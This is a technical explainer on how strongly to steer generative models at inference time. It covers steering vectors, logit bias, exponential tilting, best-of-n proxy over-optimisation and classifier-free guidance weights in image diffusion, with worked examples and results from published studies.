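# How strongly to steer a model at inference time, and what over-steering costs

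## What steering strength is and what it can cost

Developers can change what a generative model produces while it runs, without retraining it, by altering the numbers it computes on its way to an output. Steering strength sets the size of that alteration. A well-known example of strong steering is a modified version of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic opened to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. Its engineers had amplified an internal signal that normally becomes active when the model processes a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. In typical responses listed in Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on a drive across the bridge, including the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled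 *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The research behind the demo, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), tested a wider range of steering strengths. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity down into millions of "features", each a direction that tends to match one recognisable concept. They could then hold a feature at any multiple of the highest value it reached on a large sample of text. Values inside the ordinary range rarely had an interesting effect. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. Setting a feature to around a hundred times its maximum typically reduced the output to nonsense, such as one token (a word or a fragment of a word) repeated endlessly.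 Most of their experiments used multiples between −10 and 10.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that too small a push fails to produce the target behaviour and too large a push makes the model's performance collapse. Over-steering begins where a further push harms quality, variety or other behaviour more than it improves the target behaviour. The usable range is the set of strengths that change the target behaviour while keeping quality acceptable.

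### How the models produce an output

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token of the text so far it holds a vector, often thousands of numbers long, and this vector is the token's hidden state at a given layer (researchers also speak of the "residual stream"). The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens, and a second part processes the result. After the final layer the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix, which gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $y$ into probabilities:

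$$p_z = \frac{e^{y_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{y_{z'}}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The draw is random, so the same prompt can give different texts on different runs.

Diffusion models, which make most AI-generated images, work on the whole picture at once. During training, developers blend each image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to estimate the noise in the blend. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and subtracts the network's noise estimate to get a rough guess at a clean picture. It then takes a small step towards that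 guess and estimates again. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, tried this loop with 128, 256 and 1,024 steps and found 256 a good balance between quality and speed. The early guesses are blurry because many different pictures could produce the same noisy image, and the best single estimate is an average of them. Details become clearer as the noise decreases. A different starting noise leads to a different picture, and some samplers also add fresh noise along the way.

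### Where the push goes in

Inference-time steering changes a model's intermediate results while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Setting the strength back to its neutral value restores the original model. Prompting changes only the input, and fine-tuning changes the weights. Anthropic made the same distinction for Golden Gate Claude, which relied on neither a hidden instruction to play a bridge nor extra training. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used both prompting and fine-tuning. Its prompts told the model it was a chatbot specialising in some concept, such as carrots, and its fine-tuning used 400 sentences about each of 60 concepts. Steering is attractive in practice because operators can adjust its strength. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026)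 point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that a prompt has no explicit mechanism for turning a behaviour up by degrees, and that fine-tuning requires another round of training.

For diffusion models the dial is the guidance weight. Ho and Salimans trained a single network both with and without the condition $c$ (a class label such as "malamute", or in other systems a text prompt) by deleting the label from a random share of the training examples. The network can therefore make two noise estimates at every step, one conditional and one unconditional, and guidance extrapolates along the difference between them:

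$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + \gamma\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)]$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the model ignores the label, and with $\gamma = 1$ it samples from its plain conditional distribution. Above 1 it goes past the conditional estimate. For example, if the unconditional estimate for a pixel were 2 and the conditional one 3, a weight of 4 would give 6. This numbering follows Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. Ho and Salimans count from zero instead, so their $w = 3$ is a guidance weight of 4, and it is easy to misread a published setting by 1.

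For language models the simplest dial is a logit bias. The operator picks some tokens and adds a number to their logits before the softmax:

$$y'_z = y_z + b_z$$

In the three-token example, a bias of 2 on the last token raises its logit from 0 to 2 and its probability from 9% to 42%. In general, a bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds against the unbiased tokens by $e^b$. OpenAI's API accepts values from −100 to 100. Values between −1 and 1 nudge a token's probability, while −100 or 100 should in effect ban the token or force it, since $e^{100}$ has 44 digits. The method works only on tokens that someone can list in advance, so it is awkward for steering topic or tone. More elaborate versions recompute the bias at every step.

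A steering vector acts earlier, on the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering coefficient. To build $v$, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a model generate 500 texts that show a trait, such as joy, and 500 that do not. They averaged the hidden states for each set and subtracted one average from the other. Because every later layer computes on the shifted state, the effect on the logits is much harder to predict than that of a logit bias. Templeton and colleagues use a similar method that sets the amount of a feature to a fixed value at every token, whatever the amount was before.

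These settings have no common unit, so a guidance weight of 4, a logit bias of 4 and a steering coefficient of 4 are not comparable. Even within activation steering, coefficients are not directly comparable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors built from averages with vectors taken from a trained classifier. On two of the three models tested, the classifier vectors needed coefficients about 20 times larger for a similar effect. A coefficient means little unless the reader also knows the model, the layer and the vector it multiplies.

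### What a push can cost

Adherence is how far an output shows the behaviour, topic or condition that someone asked for. Coherence is whether a single output is fluent, consistent and relevant to its prompt. Both may stay high at moderate strengths, but an output can also have very high adherence and very little coherence. When Macocco and colleagues steered a small language model towards carrots, it kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is entirely about carrots but useless.

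In one experiment in *Steerable by Design* (2026), on a version of the open model Pythia-2.8B, raising the strength of a steering vector from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but reduced the combined score for fluency and instruction-following from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the combined score had fallen to 0.04, while the concept score was still rising because the grader detected traces of the concept in output that was no longer language. Someone who tuned the strength using only the concept score would therefore see no reason to stop increasing it.

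Fan and colleagues label each output by whether it shows the target concept and coherently answers the prompt. In one example, the model is asked what machine learning is and steered to include emojis. An under-steered response is an ordinary definition with no emojis, a successful one is the same definition with a couple of emojis, and an over-steered one is an unbroken row of emojis. The labels are useful, but they cover only these two criteria, one response at a time. A strength could count as a success even if it made every response nearly identical or damaged the model's arithmetic.

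The first of those failures is a loss of diversity, which is how much outputs differ when a user makes the same request many times. You can't detect it from a single output. When Ho and Salimans generated sets of pictures of malamutes, a breed of sled dog, at increasing guidance weights, each picture became more convincing but the set became less varied. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the same trade-off for images made from text prompts, where guidance gives sharper and more faithful pictures but suppresses the less likely ones. When strong steering leaves only a few typical outputs, the result is called mode collapse. (Researchers also use that term for a separate failure during training.) A person who wants one good picture of a dog may never notice the loss, but Ho and Salimans warned about applications in which some parts of the data are already underrepresented, because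 a less varied sampler is liable to drop those parts.

General ability is how well the steered model still performs on tasks unrelated to the target, such as exam questions. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test held up reasonably well between −5 and 5, which they called the "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside that range.

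Even within the sweet spot, where steering was safe for the model's abilities, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. The rise in age bias is an off-target effect, meaning a change in behaviour that the steering was not meant to affect. A model with off-target effects can still answer fluently and knowledgeably, so this setting would have passed a test of knowledge alone. Yang and colleagues designed their evaluation suite around this problem. It scores the target effect separately from side effects on language quality, task ability, and safety and reliability.

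### The measures

Experiments on over-steering mostly rely on a handful of measures, some of which mislead at exactly the strengths where they matter most.

- FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of real and generated images, after an image-recognition network has reduced each image to a list of features; lower is better, and both poor pictures and missing variety raise it.
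- The Inception Score rises when an image classifier can label each generated picture with confidence and the pictures as a whole spread over many classes.
- Recall, for an image generator, is the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones, so it falls when the generator stops producing some kinds of picture.
- The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different items a set contains, from 1 when all are identical up to the size of the set when no two are alike.
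- Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model assigns to a text, so predictable text scores low, even when it is predictable because it repeats itself.
- The type-token ratio divides the number of distinct words in a text by the total number of words; the carrot sentence written out twice has 6 distinct words among 20, a ratio of 0.3.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and serves as a stand-in for general ability.
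- A language-model judge is a second model that reads each output and grades it against written criteria, commonly with a 0, 1 or 2 each for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction.

Researchers often combine a judge's grades using a harmonic mean, an average that low values dominate. Yang and colleagues set it to zero whenever any grade is zero, so a response that earns full marks for carrots but none for fluency scores zero overall.

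## What a stronger push does to a probability distribution

A logit bias multiplies the odds of chosen tokens by a fixed factor. Several other kinds of steering do the same or nearly the same thing, using a graded score instead of a list of tokens. Statisticians call the general operation exponential tilting. It is simple enough that we can work out the benefits and drawbacks of extra strength on paper.

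### Tilting

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the unsteered model gives to an output $x$, and let $s(x)$ be a score for how far $x$ shows the wanted behaviour. Tilting with strength $\lambda$ gives

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda s(x)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\lambda s(x)}$$

The divisor $Z(\lambda)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original distribution. $x$ can be a single token or a whole text, and the choice matters a good deal.

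Tilting multiplies the odds of output $x$ against output $y$ by $e^{\lambda(s(x) - s(y))}$, so equal steps in $\lambda$ multiply the odds by the same factor. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, which is one reason a strength tuned for one scorer does not carry over to another. A logit bias of $b$ is the special case where the chosen tokens score 1, all others score 0 and $\lambda = b$.

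Sampling temperature is another special case. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalises. Since $p^{1/T} = p \cdot e^{(1/T - 1)\ln p}$, this is tilting with $s(x) = \ln p(x)$ and $\lambda = 1/T - 1$. A temperature of 0.5 gives $\lambda = 1$ and turns the three-token distribution of 67%, 24% and 9% from the previous section into about 87%, 12% and 2%. Temperatures above 1 make $\lambda$ negative and flatten the distribution. Pfrommer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that image guidance only weakly approximates this kind of exponential reweighting.

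### What each increment gains and costs

Write $E_\lambda[s]$ for the average score under the tilted distribution. Taking the logarithm of $p_\lambda(x)$ and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\ln p_\lambda(x) = s(x) - E_\lambda[s]$$

An output therefore becomes more likely as long as its score is above the current average, and less likely once the average has overtaken it. Multiplying both sides by $p_\lambda(x)\,s(x)$ and summing over all outputs gives the speed at which the average itself moves:

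$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_\lambda[s] = E_\lambda[s^2] - E_\lambda[s]^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(s)$$

As the push gets stronger, the expected score rises at a rate equal to the score's variance. When nearly all samples have the same score, the variance is close to zero, so pushing harder barely raises the expected score.

KL divergence measures how far the push has moved the distribution. It is the average, over samples from the new distribution, of the log of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. For a tilted distribution it works out as

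$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda \| p) = \lambda E_\lambda[s] - \ln Z(\lambda), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathrm{KL} = \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(s)$$

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same rate for a wider family of distributions. When $\lambda$ is small, the variance has hardly changed, so the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}_0(s)$. The gain in score grows in proportion to $\lambda$ and the divergence in proportion to its square, so a weak push raises the score with very little divergence. Dividing the divergence's rate of growth by the score's shows that, at strength $\lambda$, an extra unit of score adds $\lambda$ nats of divergence.

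As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the probability of every output except the top-scoring one goes to zero. (If several outputs tie for the top score, they keep their original proportions.) The divergence approaches $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the top output's original probability.

### Three words

Suppose a model is choosing between three words with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and scores 0, 1 and 2, so the word that best shows the behaviour is also the least likely. At $\lambda = 1$ the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, and the products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives new probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The table adds two stronger settings. Entropy, in the last column, measures spread. It is zero when one word has all the probability and reaches $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats when the three are equally likely.

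| $\lambda$ | Word scoring 0 | Word scoring 1 | Word scoring 2 | Expected score | Variance of score | KL (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 0.24 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.988 | 1.99 | 0.012 | 2.91 | 0.07 |

Increasing the strength from 0 to 1 adds 0.46 to the expected score and a quarter of a nat to the divergence. Increasing it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.24 to the score but 0.91 nats to the divergence, which is by then almost at its ceiling of $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.00$. The variance column also shows that returns can improve before they diminish. They do so here because the early push spreads probability from one dominant word over all three.

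The middle word's probability rises and then falls. Its score is 1, so by the rule above its probability rises until the average score reaches 1. This happens at $\lambda \approx 1.32$, where the probability peaks at 0.40. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens also rise and then fall under activation steering in a simplified transformer.

Entropy peaks at the same strength, reaching 1.09 nats when the probabilities are about 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. So a moderate push can make a model's output more varied if the model originally favoured a low-scoring option. Lowering the temperature can't do this, because the score is then the log-probability itself, so the favourite always has the top score and entropy only goes down.

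### The best trade, on one condition

Tilting has a property that explains why it keeps turning up. Take any other distribution $q$ over the same outputs. Writing out the definitions gives

$$\lambda E_q[s] - \mathrm{KL}(q \| p) = \ln Z(\lambda) - \mathrm{KL}(q \| p_\lambda)$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ is $p_\lambda$. The tilted distribution therefore maximises expected score minus $1/\lambda$ times the divergence, so no other distribution reaches the same expected score with a smaller divergence. A cruder method in the three-word example is to force the top word on some draws and sample normally on the rest. Matching the expected score of 1.75 requires forcing the top word on 85% of draws, which gives a divergence of 2.17 nats, compared with 2.00 for tilting.

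This guarantee is about $s$ and KL divergence, and neither is the same as quality. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, not whether they have improved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting its reward, while a small, well-aimed change could alter its behaviour substantially. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

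The score is the bigger worry. Suppose that a careful reader would rate the three words 0, 1 and 0, because the third one only looks good to the scorer. The true quality of the output is then the probability of the middle word, which goes from 0.25 to a peak of 0.40 and down to 0.012, while the measured score climbs the whole way. In general, if $r(x)$ is the true quality of an output, the same differentiation as before gives

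$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_\lambda[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r, s)$$

Increasing the steering strength improves true quality as long as true quality and score have a positive covariance among the outputs that the steered model now produces. A scorer that is right on average over ordinary outputs can be wrong about the narrow set that remains after a strong push. Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the strength at which this covariance reaches zero. True quality declines beyond that point.

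They also state a theorem that true quality has at most one peak or trough as strength increases, for any bounded true reward. This claim is too broad, as an example with four words shows. If the words have scores 0 to 3, relative frequencies of $1$, $10^{-1}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-9}$, and true qualities 0, 1, 0 and 1, then the expected quality rises to over 0.8, drops below 0.2 and rises again to over 0.9 as $\lambda$ grows. A single peak does follow if true quality rises and then falls along the scorer's ranking, and most experiments find this shape.

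### Over-optimising a proxy

Those experiments mostly use a reward model, a network trained on choices between pairs of answers to score each answer. The easiest way to steer with one at inference time is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ is a stronger push. The usual formula for the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so 8 answers give a divergence of about 1.2 nats and 60,000 give about 10.

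Best-of-$n$ is closely related to tilting. Khalaf and colleagues show that when scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-$n$ comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal tilt if $n$ is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. Their paper also tests a softer version that applies tilting to a sample of answers: it generates $n$ answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$.

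Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of what happens as $n$ grows. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the humans, and they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. The gold score first rose with the divergence and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, it followed

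$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. On this curve the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has vanished entirely at four times the divergence of the peak. They chose the formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it on a run with $n$ up to 60,000, where it held up. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated a harder push.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far past the point where length helps. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selection would partly favor outputs with high noise, but the gold score would keep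 rising.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, held the strength fixed and changed the proxy. They generated 20,000 answers to each problem with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and computed best-of-$n$ results for $n = 8{,}192$, a push of about 8 nats. On GSM8K, a set of elementary-school maths problems, selection by a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model left accuracy 5.6% below that of the unsteered model, while selection by a 7-billion-parameter one left it 13.1% above. Size was only a rough guide to how well a reward model worked, since on the harder problems of the MATH dataset a 3-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy by 41.7% and the 7-billion one by 21.7%. The same strength can therefore be harmful or very useful, depending on the quality of the reward model.

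A scorer's errors matter most at the very top of its ranking. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among its highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal was limited to the top 5%, the soft version with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached roughly 50. In a more realistic set-up, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on the choices of a larger reward model. For some of these proxies, any push lowered the true reward, so the best strength was zero. Finding the best $\lambda$ with their method requires a one-time set of true ratings, which a proxy is meant to make unnecessary.

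The amount of data used to train the proxy also limits the useful strength. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a divergence of $K$ nats can raise the true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Tilting by the true reward attains this bound exactly, since it shifts the mean by $\lambda\sigma^2$ with a divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2$ nats. This also accounts for the square root in the 2022 formula. They prove a second bound of the same form, with $K$ replaced by roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. Pushing well beyond that logarithm brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

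Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and 128 test prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, they found the strength that gave the highest gold reward under best-of-$n$ and under exponential tilting. This strength grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for best-of-$n$ and 0.991 for tilting on the smallest proxy. Using 500 times more data raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from 2.5 to only 3.6. When they made about a third of the training labels wrong, $R^2$ fell to around 0.95, and for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit just as well.

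### Tilting tokens and tilting whole texts

Best-of-$n$ scores finished texts, whereas a temperature or a logit bias acts on one token at a time. Tilting every token by some $\lambda$ is not the same as tilting the whole text by $\lambda$. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call equating the two a common misconception.

A small variant of their example shows why. A model writes A with probability 0.4, and then only one continuation is possible. Otherwise it writes B, which has three equally likely continuations. The possible texts therefore have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Text-level tilting with $\lambda = 1$ squares these and renormalises, which raises the A text, already the most likely, from 40% to 57%. Sampling token by token at temperature 0.5 instead squares and renormalises the first-token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, which lowers the A text from 40% to 31%.

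The two methods differ because token-level tilting renormalises after every token, dividing by a sum that depends on the text so far. That sum is $1^2 = 1$ after A and $3 \times (1/3)^2 = 1/3$ after B, so dividing by it multiplies the weight of every B text by 3, which text-level tilting does not do. According to a short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the two methods agree only if the product of these sums is the same for every possible text, which is hardly ever true of a real model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper that shares its main title with Karan and Du's, constructs two-token texts for which the two methods' distributions barely overlap.

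To tilt whole texts exactly while writing one token at a time, a sampler would have to weight each candidate token by what can follow it:

$$p_\lambda(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot E\!\left[e^{\lambda s(\text{full text})} \mid x_{<t},\, x_t\right]$$

The second factor is an average over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Token-level methods omit this average, so they can favour a token that looks good at the current step but leads to poor continuations.

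Approximating the look-ahead takes a lot of computation. Karan and Du repeatedly regenerate the text from a random position and accept or reject the new ending according to its probability. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports, from their own figures, that this takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on a set of maths problems. A given strength also has a harsher effect when applied to whole texts than to individual tokens, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over all its tokens. Two passages can easily differ by 20 nats. Raising text probabilities to the fourth power ($\lambda = 3$) turns odds of $e^{20}$ into $e^{80}$, so the less likely passage is almost never sampled.

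Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing samplers don't reach their target distribution at realistic budgets. One such sampler, from *Power-SMC* (2026), grows many candidate texts in parallel and periodically replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. With 64 candidates and a power of 4, the weight was concentrated on about 8 of them within 64 tokens, and the final candidates descended from only 6 distinct beginnings. On the maths question Talwar et al. examined in detail, powers of 1.5, 2 and 4 all gave samples in nearly the same narrow band of likelihood, so changing the strength setting barely changed the degree of sharpening.

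## Guidance weights in image generators

Guidance in image generators began as a kind of tilting. A picture's score was the log-probability that a classifier gave to the requested label, and one multiplier set the strength. Users of GANs (generative adversarial networks), the leading image generators at the time, could already trade some variety for better individual pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) built a similar control for diffusion models in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*.

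### Steering with a classifier

Their method needs a classifier trained on noisy pictures, because it has to work at every stage of the denoising. At each step the diffusion model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the next, slightly cleaner picture. The classifier then supplies the gradient of $\ln p(c \mid x_t)$, which is the change to the pixels that would raise the probability of the label $c$ fastest. The program multiplies this gradient by $\Sigma$ and a scale $s$, adds it to the mean and draws the next picture:

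$$x_{\text{next}} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla \ln p(c \mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big)$$

Since $s\,\nabla \ln p = \nabla \ln p^s$, the scale acts as a power on the classifier's probability, so $s$ is a tilting strength.

A guidance scale of 1 did not turn a model trained without labels into a proper conditional one, although by Bayes' rule it should have. The classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50% for the finished pictures, but to a person they didn't look like that class. Their FID was 33.0, against 10.9 for an unguided model trained with labels. Larger scales raised the classifier's probability to nearly 100%, and at a scale of 10 the FID improved to 12.0.

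Guidance worked better on a model that already received the labels. On 256-pixel pictures, precision (the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones) rose from 0.69 without guidance to 0.82 at a scale of 1 and 0.88 at a scale of 10. Recall, a measure of variety, fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then to 0.32. Going from a scale of 1 to 10 therefore raised precision by 6 points but lowered recall by 20. At a scale of 1, the guided model still produced less common compositions, such as single flamingos, close-ups of ostrich heads, and a tench (a freshwater fish) with nobody holding it. Samples from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN with a recall of 0.28, included none of these.

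### Two predictions and their difference

The extra classifier is a nuisance to train, and it also raises a suspicion. Following a classifier's gradient is how people make adversarial images, which fool a classifier without fooling a person, so a better Inception Score might only mean a fooled classifier. Ho and Salimans removed the classifier with Bayes' rule:

$$\ln p(c \mid x_t) = \ln p(x_t \mid c) - \ln p(x_t) + \ln p(c)$$

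The last term does not depend on the picture, so the classifier's gradient equals the difference between the gradients of the first two terms. A diffusion model's noise estimate approximates such a gradient multiplied by $-\sigma_t$. The difference between a conditional and an unconditional noise estimate can therefore replace the classifier.

At each denoising step, a text-to-image model runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program combines the two estimates using the guidance formula from the first section, then moves the image towards the clean picture predicted by the combined estimate. The second run roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. During training, deleting the label from 10% or 20% of examples worked about equally well, but deleting it from half worked worse.

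Ho and Salimans write that formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$, so $\gamma = 1 + w$, and $w$ measures only the push beyond the plain conditional model. Dhariwal and Nichol's scale is also measured from the conditional model when the model already has the labels. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) starts from the unconditional model, as $\gamma$ does. It lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted the method.

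Ho and Salimans also point out that the learned difference is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. This answers the suspicion about adversarial images and is one reason guidance only approximates tilting.

### The first sweep

Ho and Salimans tried weights from 1 to 5 and generated 50,000 images at each setting. Their models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The table shows some of their results, converted to $\gamma$.

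| Guidance weight | FID, 64-pixel model | Inception Score, 64-pixel | FID, 128-pixel model | Inception Score, 128-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

FID was best at 1.1 for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one. By a weight of 2, both had a worse FID than with no extra push at all, while the Inception Score was still climbing at 5. (The paper's text describes FID as decreasing over this range, but its tables show it rising.)

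Inception Score and FID diverge because only FID penalises a loss of variety within a class. As Dhariwal and Nichol note, a model that had memorised a small part of its training set could still get a high Inception Score. A generator that repeatedly drew one perfect malamute would score no lower for it, provided that it did as well for the other 999 classes. FID compares the generated set with real photographs, which include puppies, dogs seen from behind and dogs half hidden by a sledge. Strong guidance makes such pictures rarer, so the generated set looks less like the real one and FID gets worse.

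The gains in recognisability also shrink as the guidance weight rises. The 128-pixel model's Inception Score more than tripled when the weight went from 1 to 2, but increased only another 41% when it went from 2 to 5.

### Saturated colours and clipping

Ho and Salimans noticed that the colours in their pictures became saturated at a weight of 4. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, which introduced Imagen, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to a mismatch between training and sampling. Pixel values in the training pictures lie between −1 and 1, but an extrapolated guess can fall outside that range. Suppose the guess for a bright pixel is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.8 with it. At a weight of 7.5, the extrapolated guess is $0.5 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.75$. The next step then starts from a picture unlike any the network saw in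 training.

The simplest fix, static thresholding, clips every predicted pixel value to the range from −1 to 1. This helps prevent the blank images that large weights could otherwise produce, but pictures still became oversaturated and lost detail as the weight rose, because clipping turns different values, such as 1.4 and 2.75, into 1.

Saharia and colleagues' fix, dynamic thresholding, adapts the limit to each picture. At each step, the program sets $s$ to a chosen percentile of the absolute pixel values. If $s$ is above 1, it clips the pixel values to the range from $-s$ to $s$ and then divides them by $s$. With $s = 2$, pixel values of 2.75, 1.4 and 0.6 become 1, 0.7 and 0.3, so bright areas keep some of their differences. This made the pictures much more photorealistic and improved their match with the prompt, especially at very large weights.

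Many later models can't use dynamic thresholding directly. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion denoise a compressed code instead of pixels, and the code's values have no fixed range from −1 to 1. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) makes this point and adds that dynamic thresholding tends to produce images that lack detail.

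Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, measured the effect of the guidance weight on latent models, using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They measured prompt adherence with the CLIP score, the similarity between picture and caption as computed by CLIP, a network trained to match the two. On Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), raising the weight from 5 to 15 increased average saturation from 0.31 to 0.39 and worsened the FID from 91 to 113, while the CLIP score rose only from 17.1 to 17.4. On the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, saturation rose by a similar amount and the CLIP score fell slightly.

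One possible explanation for the oversaturation is that small pushes in a constant direction add up. If guidance brightens a patch of sky by 0.01 at each of 40 steps, the total is 0.4 at a multiplier of 1 and 3 at a multiplier of 7.5, whereas pushes that change sign mostly cancel. Researchers tested this by splitting the model's predictions into broad areas of colour and fine detail. The oversaturation remained when they removed the fine detail, but it decreased when they removed the broad colour signal only where it barely changed between steps. They judged the results from example pictures, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

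Very high weights also change what a picture shows. According to Pfrommer and colleagues, such weights exaggerate the features specific to the class and crowd samples around one typical picture, the one the sampler would produce if it started from zeros instead of random noise. The large models they tested showed some crowding, but it was limited. A user who generates 20 pictures from one prompt would notice the same pose and framing recurring.

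### Recent models and their defaults

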